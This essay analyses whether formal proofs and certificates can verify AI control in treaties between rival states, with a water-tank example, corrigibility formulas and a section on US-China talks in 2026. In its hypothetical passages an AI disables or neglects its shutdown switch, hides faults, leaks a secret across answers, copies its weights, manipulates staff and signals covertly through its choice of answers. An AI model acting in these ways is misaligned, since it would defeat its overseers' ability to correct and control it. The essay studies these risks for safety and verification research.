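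A proof that each of an AI's answers is safe also doesn't show that the answers are safe together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that some combinations of safe queries to a model are unsafe. Suppose a certificate shows that no single answer ever contains the whole six-digit code for the tank's drain valve. The AI could still reveal the code, without violating the certificate's guarantee, by giving three digits today and the other three tomorrow.

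### What the uncovered part costs

Let $L$ be the event that people lose control of the AI over some period, and let $F$ be the event that at least one certified property fails in reality. Every loss of control happens either with such a failure or without one, so

$$\Pr[L] \;\le\; \Pr[F] + \Pr[L \text{ and not } F].$$

By the union bound, the chance of losing control of an AI is at most the sum of two probabilities. The first is the chance that some certified property fails. It isn't zero even after a perfect proof, because the world model may be wrong, the machine may differ from its description, or the AI may get around the gatekeeper. The second is the chance of losing control while every certified property holds.

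Suppose the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.05. The chance of losing control is then at most 0.050001. If the proving state spends years making its certified properties a thousand times more reliable, this limit falls to 0.050000001. Reducing the second term from 0.05 to 0.04 would lower the limit by about ten thousand times as much.

More proofs can still help if they cover new dangers. Suppose the 0.05 consists of 0.03 for the AI copying its weights out over the network, 0.01 for it persuading staff to do something foolish, and 0.01 for dangers nobody has thought of. If a new certificate rules out the copying, and its property also fails with a probability of only 0.000001, the limit drops to 0.020002. A state with a limited budget for proofs should first look for dangers that its existing proofs don't cover.

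Rival states may disagree about the figure of 0.05, because no certificate supplies it. The proving state might put it at 0.001 and the checking state at 0.2, and both would largely be guessing. If the checking state keeps its own figure, it can't put the limit below 0.2, even after accepting every certificate.

For some systems, the risk that a narrow proof doesn't cover is tiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a future self-driving car that drives better than any human. It would be highly autonomous and highly intelligent in its one field, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it couldn't do anything else. Similarly, a two-neuron tank controller can't persuade anyone to do anything. A narrow proof can therefore settle most of what a rival wants to know about a narrow system. Rivals worry about general-purpose models, though, and for those the same proof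 leaves most of the risk unaddressed.

### Writing control as a formula

It would help to prove control directly instead of assembling it from narrow properties, but that requires a definition of control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that nobody can achieve it. This definition demands more predictability than control needs. Nobody can predict what a trillion-parameter model will propose to the tank's gatekeeper, yet the water stays in range. The definition also leaves out who controls the requirements. An AI could be perfectly predictable and meet every requirement while one official writes them all and nobody can overrule him.

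A narrower attempt is a shutdown condition:

$$\text{press}(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{off}(s) \ \text{ for some } s \text{ with } t \le s \le t+10.$$

An engineer can prove that a relay will cut the power and turn a machine off within ten seconds whenever somebody presses a button. The proof doesn't cover anything the AI has already set in motion, such as copies of itself, programs on other computers or instructions that staff will carry out tomorrow. The proven property also holds if nobody ever presses the button, so an AI can satisfy it by hiding the fault that would have made somebody press it.

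A designer might therefore add that the AI must not influence the decision to press:

$$\Pr[\text{press} \mid \text{the AI's policy}] = \Pr[\text{press} \mid \text{the AI does nothing}].$$

This rule is too strict because it forbids an AI from honestly reporting a fault in itself. Such a report breaks the rule by making the operators more likely to switch the AI off. To allow honest reports, the designer needs a formal distinction between informing people and manipulating them, and a model that predicts how the operators will react.

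Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or deceiving them. They can formalise this through the AI's goals instead of its actions. Suppose the AI scores 10 points for finishing its job and 0 if the operators switch it off, which they will do with probability 0.2. Its expected score is 8, and disabling the switch would raise this to 10, so it has a reason to disable the switch if doing so loses it fewer than 2 points. The designer can remove this motive by also awarding 10 points for being switched off.

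But now the AI has no reason to keep the switch working. If a mouse chews through the wire and repairing it would lower the AI's score by 0.1 points, the AI leaves the wire broken. The designer can add a reward for repairs, but then has to consider the next case, such as the AI building a second AI that has none of these rewards. A proof would also have to show that the network pursues the score in the formula, and nobody knows how to determine a large network's goals from its weights.

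### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A more radical objection is that proving an AI safe is mathematically impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which holds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

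No algorithm can decide, for every possible controller, whether it keeps a water tank safe. Take any program $Q$ and build a controller that holds the water at 5 metres while it runs $Q$, then opens the drain valve if $Q$ ever finishes. The tank is safe exactly when $Q$ runs for ever. An algorithm that could decide whether every controller is safe could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory in this way to argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible.

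The usual reply is that a treaty needs only a checker that accepts a program if and only if it comes with a valid proof, not an algorithm that can judge every program. The controller that runs $Q$ comes without a proof, so the checker rejects it without anyone having to find out whether $Q$ finishes. The checker will also reject some safe programs, but their owners can rewrite them until they can be proved safe, which is how people already produce verified software.

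This reply works against Rice's theorem, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once, even if it may answer "don't know". They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

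The proof uses a program that does the opposite of what the system predicts. Let $A$ be an AI that judges controllers for the checking state and always reaches a verdict. Let $G$ be a controller that first runs $A$ on $G$ itself. If $A$ outputs "safe", $G$ opens the drain valve, and otherwise it does nothing. An accurate $A$ can't output "safe", because $G$ would then open the valve. So $G$ does nothing, and is safe. Anyone who trusts $A$ can conclude this, but $A$ can never output the correct verdict. If the designers add an exception for $G$, the same method produces a new program that the improved judge can't classify correctly.

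Panigrahy and Sharan stress that this is a worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of other problems. Rejecting $G$ does no harm under a treaty, because no waterworks needs a controller that consults the inspector and then does the opposite. But the theorem does count against replacing all human experts with one AI judge that both states trust completely.

Gumbau Mezquita's more original argument concerns AI that rewrites itself. He concedes that someone can in principle check a fixed, finite system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. He therefore rejects a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to avoid undecidability by allowing only finite systems that are certain to halt. In his view, only an AI that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer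 general, can have a lasting certificate.

The tank's gatekeeper looks like a counterexample. Its proof holds for every sequence of proposals, so the AI can rewrite itself every night without affecting the certificate, as long as it can't rewrite the gatekeeper. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields, along with proof-carrying code, and regards them as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, because an AI behind a gatekeeper can't do anything useful that the gatekeeper is unable to check.

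A state could also demand a new proof for each new version. Gumbau Mezquita warns that if the new version starts work before the check is finished, an uncertified AI is in charge in the meantime. The old version, or a simple backup, has to stay in control until the checker accepts the new one.

He also proves that for any verification scheme that looks only at behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some changing system passes every check while it keeps violating the property. He suggests that every verifier that finishes running is limited in this way, but the tank certificate covers infinitely many water levels in a few lines because it uses the controller's formula instead of samples. The theorem is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to proofs.

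*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that even if somebody built a safe system, nobody could prove that it was safe. Much of its support comes from quoted experts who doubt that anyone can prove interesting properties of extremely complex systems. The experts may well be right about large networks that weren't designed to make such proofs possible, but their view is a prediction about engineering, not a theorem.

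### Is proof the only path?

By contrast, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to general AI that people can be sure of controlling. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached, and chips would run only code that comes with a proof. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed systems would mostly not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

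Replacing large networks with readable code would avoid the limits on proofs about those networks. Someone would first have to extract what a network has learned and turn it into code, and the best results so far are for networks with a single layer.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlled AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

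This is right in principle for a fully described computer, although the proof may be too long for anyone to write down. It doesn't carry over to the world around the computer. In Gödel's theorem, a model is any situation consistent with the axioms. If the axioms don't limit rainfall, the tank can't be proved safe, because a 3-metre storm is consistent with them. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that such a storm will ever come, or that an AI could cause one.

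Tegmark and Omohundro are more convincing when they say that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. But a proof protects people only from what its specification rules out. They mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". A proof that the missiles could launch only with the correct code would have been valid that whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

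One partial answer to the coverage problem is to require proofs in many places. Terrorists using AI to make and spread a virus would need software to design it, chips to run the software, a machine to synthesise the DNA and perhaps drones to release it. Each of these could require its own proof of safety. If each of the four layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for redundant components. But a clever attacker will look for a way around all four layers at once, for example by using equipment made before the rules, and a rival state may refuse to install the layers.

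### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the best-known reply to Tegmark and Omohundro. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, that the most feared threats are too complicated to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. He expects AI to speed up proof writing long before it can help much with modeling. He also disputes the claim about minimal trust because of the binding problem.

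Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's computer design for bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Perfect software would therefore leave about 80 per cent of the risk, which is the second term of the union bound.

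Martinez Suñe objected that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is true of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, though Tegmark and Omohundro write in more absolute terms.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gave a longer answer in early 2025. It accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be reliable without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann replies that to show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells lets it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

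Ammann is right that this is a much smaller task than simulating a body, although she admits that it is beyond present abilities. But her test would only show that a DNA sequence can't infect people. A sequence that passes could still encode a toxin or a disease of wheat, so passing wouldn't establish everything that a treaty would mean by "harmless".

Another exchange concerns AI skilled at manipulating people. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could either give that answer or decline, so it could send at most one bit per question. For tasks with several right answers, she would limit how much information the AI's choice among them can carry. If 1,024 pump schedules are equally acceptable, an AI that picks one every day can send 10 bits a day, or about 456 bytes a year, which is enough for a short paragraph. One commenter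 on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of valuable work would fit such restrictions, and how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology without them. These are fair questions, and under a cautious enough model of people, an AI would be allowed to say almost nothing to them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the hope of proving non-trivial safety properties "risible". The critic liked the idea of monitoring systems while they run, but thought it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This last point seems mistaken, because the tank's guarantee holds only if no storm adds more than a metre, and the owner learns of such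 a storm through monitoring.

This exchange leaves little support for the claim that proof is the only path to control. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety, doesn't claim to solve the problem of giving AI good goals, and considers her approach unsuitable for chatbots. She recommends it for fields that people already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson also expects verified code to be useful. They still disagree, mostly about how quickly AI can extend good models to harder fields. So far, the evidence fits Dickson's forecast rather well. AI has become much better at writing proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro also predicted, but people still have to work out the specifications and assumptions, which is slow.

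### Proofs inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include proofs, tests, measurements and expert judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for a "positive safety case" that may rest on theory, experiment or both. They give bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and nobody wants to learn about loss of control over AI through repeated failures.

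A safety case for the tank might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Can the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| If the disturbance is at most 1 metre per step, the water stays in range | Proof certificate | Yes, on its own computers |
| The disturbance is at most 1 metre per step | Rain records and joint measurements | Partly |
| The AI reaches the pump only through the gatekeeper | Inspections and attempted break-ins | Only with access to the site |
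| The AI poses no other serious danger | Tests, incident reports and expert judgement | Mostly not |

The last row is the coverage premise. Listing it separately keeps readers from assuming that the other rows are as certain as the first, and it gives the rival a specific claim to dispute. A state that wanted to impress could still supply two hundred certificates for the first row and a single paragraph for the last, so the checking state should read the last row first.

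In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, suggest that an ideal agreement might let states develop or deploy dangerous AI only after international approval of a safety case. For most of their analysis, they use a limit on the computing power for training as a stand-in, because researchers don't understand AI safety well enough.

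Their reason applies mainly to the last row of the table. Scher and Thiergart warn that even with secure hardware and certainty about which model is being tested, many important properties may remain impossible to verify, because the science of testing AI is still young. Two rivals can't sensibly approve a safety case before they agree on what would make one convincing. After approval, they would also have to monitor every copy of the deployed model to confirm that it stays within its safety case. Scher and Thiergart consider it a promising approach to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and then watch that data centre closely.

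Checking a limit on training only requires counting operations, so states don't have to agree on whether an AI is under control. But the number of operations is an indirect measure of danger, and a model below the limit may still be dangerous.

### Claims that narrow proofs do support

Ammann gives two examples of properties that parties could check without trusting each other: that a DNA sequence awaiting synthesis hasn't been flagged as dangerous, and that a computing cluster hasn't used more than a certain number of operations to train a model. Neither property concerns whether an AI is under control, but each could matter to a rival, since a pathogen can cross a border whoever made it, and a cap on training slows the other side's most advanced projects.

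Such a claim should specify the system, the period and the assumptions. For the DNA machine, it might be "Every sequence that this machine made in June passed the agreed screening program." For the cluster, it would be "The work in these committed logs adds up to less than the agreed limit." A certificate can establish the arithmetic in the second claim, but inspectors have to establish that the logs are complete.

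Several of the simpler treaty rules fit the same form. A state could prove that its launch software sends no command without a recorded confirmation for that target, or that a certain server can contact only the addresses on a list. For the tank, it could prove that the gatekeeper blocks any command that would flood the neighbour's fields in a storm of up to a metre.

A certificate should reassure a government only about the risk it covers. A government that accepts a certificate for the limit of 1,000 bytes per second can worry much less about the AI's weights leaking over that connection, but no less about the AI persuading an engineer to carry them out on a disk.

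## How would two governments exchange and use certificates?

Dalrymple and colleagues claimed that certificates would let rivals coordinate with minimal trust, but they didn't work out who would send what to whom. The eight steps in the table fill this gap by combining the methods described so far. No government has proposed this sequence. It assumes that either state might cheat, because the state checking a certificate can also abuse the exchange.

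| Step | How a state could cheat | What the other side would see |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the world model and specification | The proving state leaves out a second pump, or the checking state insists on impossible storms | The missing pump only on a site visit; the impossible storms at once |
| Build separate checkers | Either state keeps quiet about a bug in the shared rules | Nothing, until it finds the bug too |
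| Commit to the system | The proving state commits to a harmless dummy | A commitment that looks normal |
| Deliver the proof | The proving state sends a false proof, or the checking state claims that a good one failed | A rejection, unless the false proof exploits a bug; a claim that the proving state can test by running its own checker |
| Bind the proof to the machine | The proving state runs other software, or adds a cable around the gatekeeper | A mismatch, if inspectors look in the right place |
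| Monitor | The proving state feeds the gauge a false level, or the checking state uses its sensors to spy | Readings that disagree with independent ones; a sensor that sends more data than agreed |
| Renew | The proving state ignores the expiry date, or the checking state stalls to win concessions | A missing certificate; a late answer |
| Handle a failed check | The proving state blames a broken cable, or the checking state turns a small fault into a pretext | Whatever inspectors find |

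A false proof is one of the easier deceptions to catch, because the checking state runs the proof checker at home. The files won't reveal a dummy system, an unlisted pump or an extra cable, so people have to look for these on site.

### A waterworks on the border

Suppose the tank stands near a border, and an overflow would flood the rival's fields. The tank's owner wants an AI to run the pump and offers the rival a certificate for the gatekeeper that checks each of the AI's commands.

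The states measure the site together and agree that the disturbance never exceeds $D = 1.5$ metres per step. The gatekeeper lets a command through only if it aims within $g$ metres of 5. With a strong enough pump, the water stays between 3 and 7 metres if

$$g + D \le 2.$$

So $g$ can be at most 0.5, and the AI may aim only for levels between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The owner's original figure of 1 metre for $D$ would have allowed any level between 4 and 6 metres, so the owner gives up some use of its tank to satisfy its cautious rival.

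Each state then writes its own checker. Before any real certificate arrives, the two states could exchange 200 practice certificates, half of them deliberately faulty, and compare verdicts. If the checkers give different verdicts on a file, either one of them has a bug or the agreed rules are ambiguous. The number of practice files should stay small, because the owner could also use them to probe the rival's checker if its code is secret.

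The owner publishes the gatekeeper's code, the proof and a hash of both, without having to reveal anything about the AI. Both states record the hash, so neither can later claim that the other sent or received a different file.

If each side has waterworks to certify, neither will want to go first, because the first to publish reveals its world model and may get nothing back. They could exchange certificates for one plant each per month. A state that stopped after receiving its rival's certificate would then gain information about only one plant without giving any in return.

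Inspectors next compare the installed code with the published hash, trace the cables and pipes, and seal a device at the pump that sends the rival a signed message every minute. If ordinary network faults lose one message in 10,000, about 53 will go missing each year, so a treaty that treated every gap as a violation would produce a false alarm about once a week. Waiting for ten missing messages in a row would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would give the owner several minutes to disconnect the gatekeeper, and the tank can overflow in one step. The device can reduce this problem by storing its readings and sending them when the connection returns, so the rival can still see what happened during a short gap.

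The certificate might last a year. The owner can replace the AI at any time, but needs a new certificate to change the gatekeeper, the pump or the pipes. To stop the rival from stalling, the treaty could make a new certificate take effect after 30 days unless the rival identifies a step of the proof that fails or a mismatch at the site.

When a check fails, the states should start with the explanations that are quickest to test. Comparing hashes shows within minutes whether the file arrived intact. Rerunning the disputed step in both checkers might take a day, and sending inspectors a week. The simple backup controller can run the tank in the meantime, but the rival can be sure that it is doing so only if the sealed device still works. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.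 A device that let the rival switch off the pump without anyone else's approval would need such a safeguard.

### A frontier general-purpose model

Suppose a state wants to certify its most capable general-purpose AI, and its rival asks for proof that people can always control it. The exchange stops when the two sides try to write the specification, because nobody has a suitable formula for that property or a model of everything the AI might affect.

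The exchange would get further if the states asked only that the model never print the DNA sequence of one particular virus, for any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. This rule requires no model of the outside world, each state can write a checker for it, and the owner can commit to the weights. The exchange would still stop at the delivery of the proof, because no existing verifier can cover every such prompt for a model of this size.

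The proving state could certify a filter instead. A short program that compares every output with the forbidden sequence is easy to prove correct, and the remaining steps would work much as they did for the waterworks. But the model could still print the sequence backwards, and its owner could run another copy without the filter.

The governments could instead replace the safety proof with proven test results. The owner commits to the model, the rival draws 10,000 questions, and the owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed model gave the reported answers. At the price Solberg measured for Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model, this would cost about \$640 for answers of 4,096 tokens. Solberg also estimates that such a system would expose a closed model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, and this test would use up half of them. If the model answered every question safely, the rival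 could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 questions of that kind, but the model could still contain a hidden trigger.

### What a refusal reveals

A state may refuse to provide a certificate because its system is unsafe, it wants to protect a secret, or its engineers can't produce the proof. How much the rival should infer from a refusal depends on how often honest states refuse.

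A missing certificate is weaker evidence of a bad system when owners of good systems also withhold theirs. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems lack the promised property, and their owners never produce a certificate. If the owners of 5 per cent of the 90 good systems also refuse, about 69 per cent of refusals come from bad systems. If the owners of half the good systems refuse, to protect secrets, the figure drops to 18 per cent. Nobody can produce the certificate for a frontier model, so if all 100 systems are frontier models, the rival's estimate that any one of them is bad stays at 10 per cent.

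Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal itself a violation. This seems fair for a waterworks gatekeeper, because an honest owner can nearly always certify one. But it would be unfair for a frontier model, where a hostile government could demand an impossible proof as a pretext for accusing its rival.

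Zero-knowledge proofs make a refusal more informative because they weaken secrecy as an excuse. A government can still cite secrecy, because the proven statement can itself reveal something, as the range for the tank's secret gain did.

### Effects on the race

Helping a rival prove properties of its AI may also strengthen the rival. In the HACMS trials, verified software made a drone much harder to hijack. The same methods would protect an enemy's drones, and an intelligence agency might lose access to the enemy's computers. States can limit this risk by sharing only the proof format and the logical rules while keeping their best verifiers secret. Still, each would give the other a reason to improve its verifiers.

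Certificates can also encourage wider use of AI. Suppose a gatekeeper cuts the yearly chance of an accident at a plant from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and its owner then puts AI in 1,000 plants instead of 50. The expected number of accidents rises from one every two years to one a year. The owner may consider this worthwhile because of what the AI produces, but a neighbour downstream would suffer the floods and receive none of the profits.

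The word "proved" can mislead officials who never see the proof's assumptions. Suppose the yearly risk of a flood is 1 per cent from bad commands and 2 per cent from someone bypassing the gatekeeper. A certificate removes the risk from bad commands. If the rival's government then cuts its inspections because engineers have "proved" the system safe, and the risk of a bypass doubles, the total rises from 3 to 4 per cent. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the number of inspections in advance, so that nobody can use a certificate to justify cutting them.

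### Proofs in proposals for verifying AI agreements

Proofs of safety have only a small place in the main proposals for verifying agreements on AI. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared models and outputs were produced as their owner says, whether those models have the required properties, whether the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and whether there are hidden data centres. A certificate could help answer the second question, though Baker and colleagues mainly have evaluations in mind for it. They propose six layers of verification, from security features in chips to espionage, and think each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. If several were used together, the others could still verify compliance when one failed.

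Scher and Thiergart choose three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and checking that model evaluations are authentic. For the training limit, a data centre can keep a register of its work and show that too little computing time is left over for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that declared work used 6.9 million of them each month, only 300,000 a month are left, and a forbidden run that needs 5 million would take almost 17 months.

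Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to give small groups of chips, for example 128, fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. A group can then send out a model's answers, which are short, but can't efficiently exchange the huge volumes of corrections that chips share when training a large model together. The states can check such a limit by examining cables and switches, without reading any code.

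Governments can count chip-hours without agreeing on what a safe AI is, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still show separately that a technical rule addresses the danger that worries governments. A compute limit may therefore fail to cover that danger, much as a narrow proof may.

Scher and Thiergart suggest two more ambitious ideas that would partly replace certificates. An AI that both states trust could examine a secret model and reveal only its verdict. Developers could also design AI systems to refuse orders that violate an international agreement. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for later ones. The rival would also need a way to confirm that the state hadn't retrained the system to obey such orders.

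Most of the mechanisms Scher and Thiergart discuss need years of development, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on such access, and they explicitly assume strong political support for cooperation.

### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' existing trade talks, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Chinese Vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Having economic officials in charge may make it easier to keep talking, but it is an odd basis for arms-control inspections.

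After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

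An incident channel would be useful at the last step of a certificate exchange, when a check fails and someone has to explain why. It could also be useful long before any certificates exist. As of mid-November, however, public statements hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

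In a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to next exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also warned against illusions about their differences. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relationship and manage disagreements carefully, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

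Exchanging testing practices requires much less of either government than exchanging certificates, because each can explain how it tests models without giving the other access to its models, results or buildings. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China AI talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards a shared specification, but it would not yet give either government a way to check compliance.

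At the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, the US and China reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

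Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi had urged countries in July to cooperate and take advantage of open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Publishing a model's weights would help with one part of the exchange, because a rival can then check a proof about them without zero-knowledge cryptography, but it wouldn't show which model an army uses.

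Analysts give reasons to doubt that a treaty is close. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and suggested that both sides may start with easier subjects to build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to write a specification that covers the errors they fear most.

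But American policy also aims to keep a lead over China. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. A government that relies on its lead has little reason to slow down in exchange for a certificate, and it should worry about what its own certificates would reveal.

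UDN reports that the United States and China confirmed another AI dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Officials at the dialogue could begin by testing an openly published model. Each side would run the other's tests on it and compare the scores. This would reveal no secret weights and would show whether the two countries measure the same dangers.
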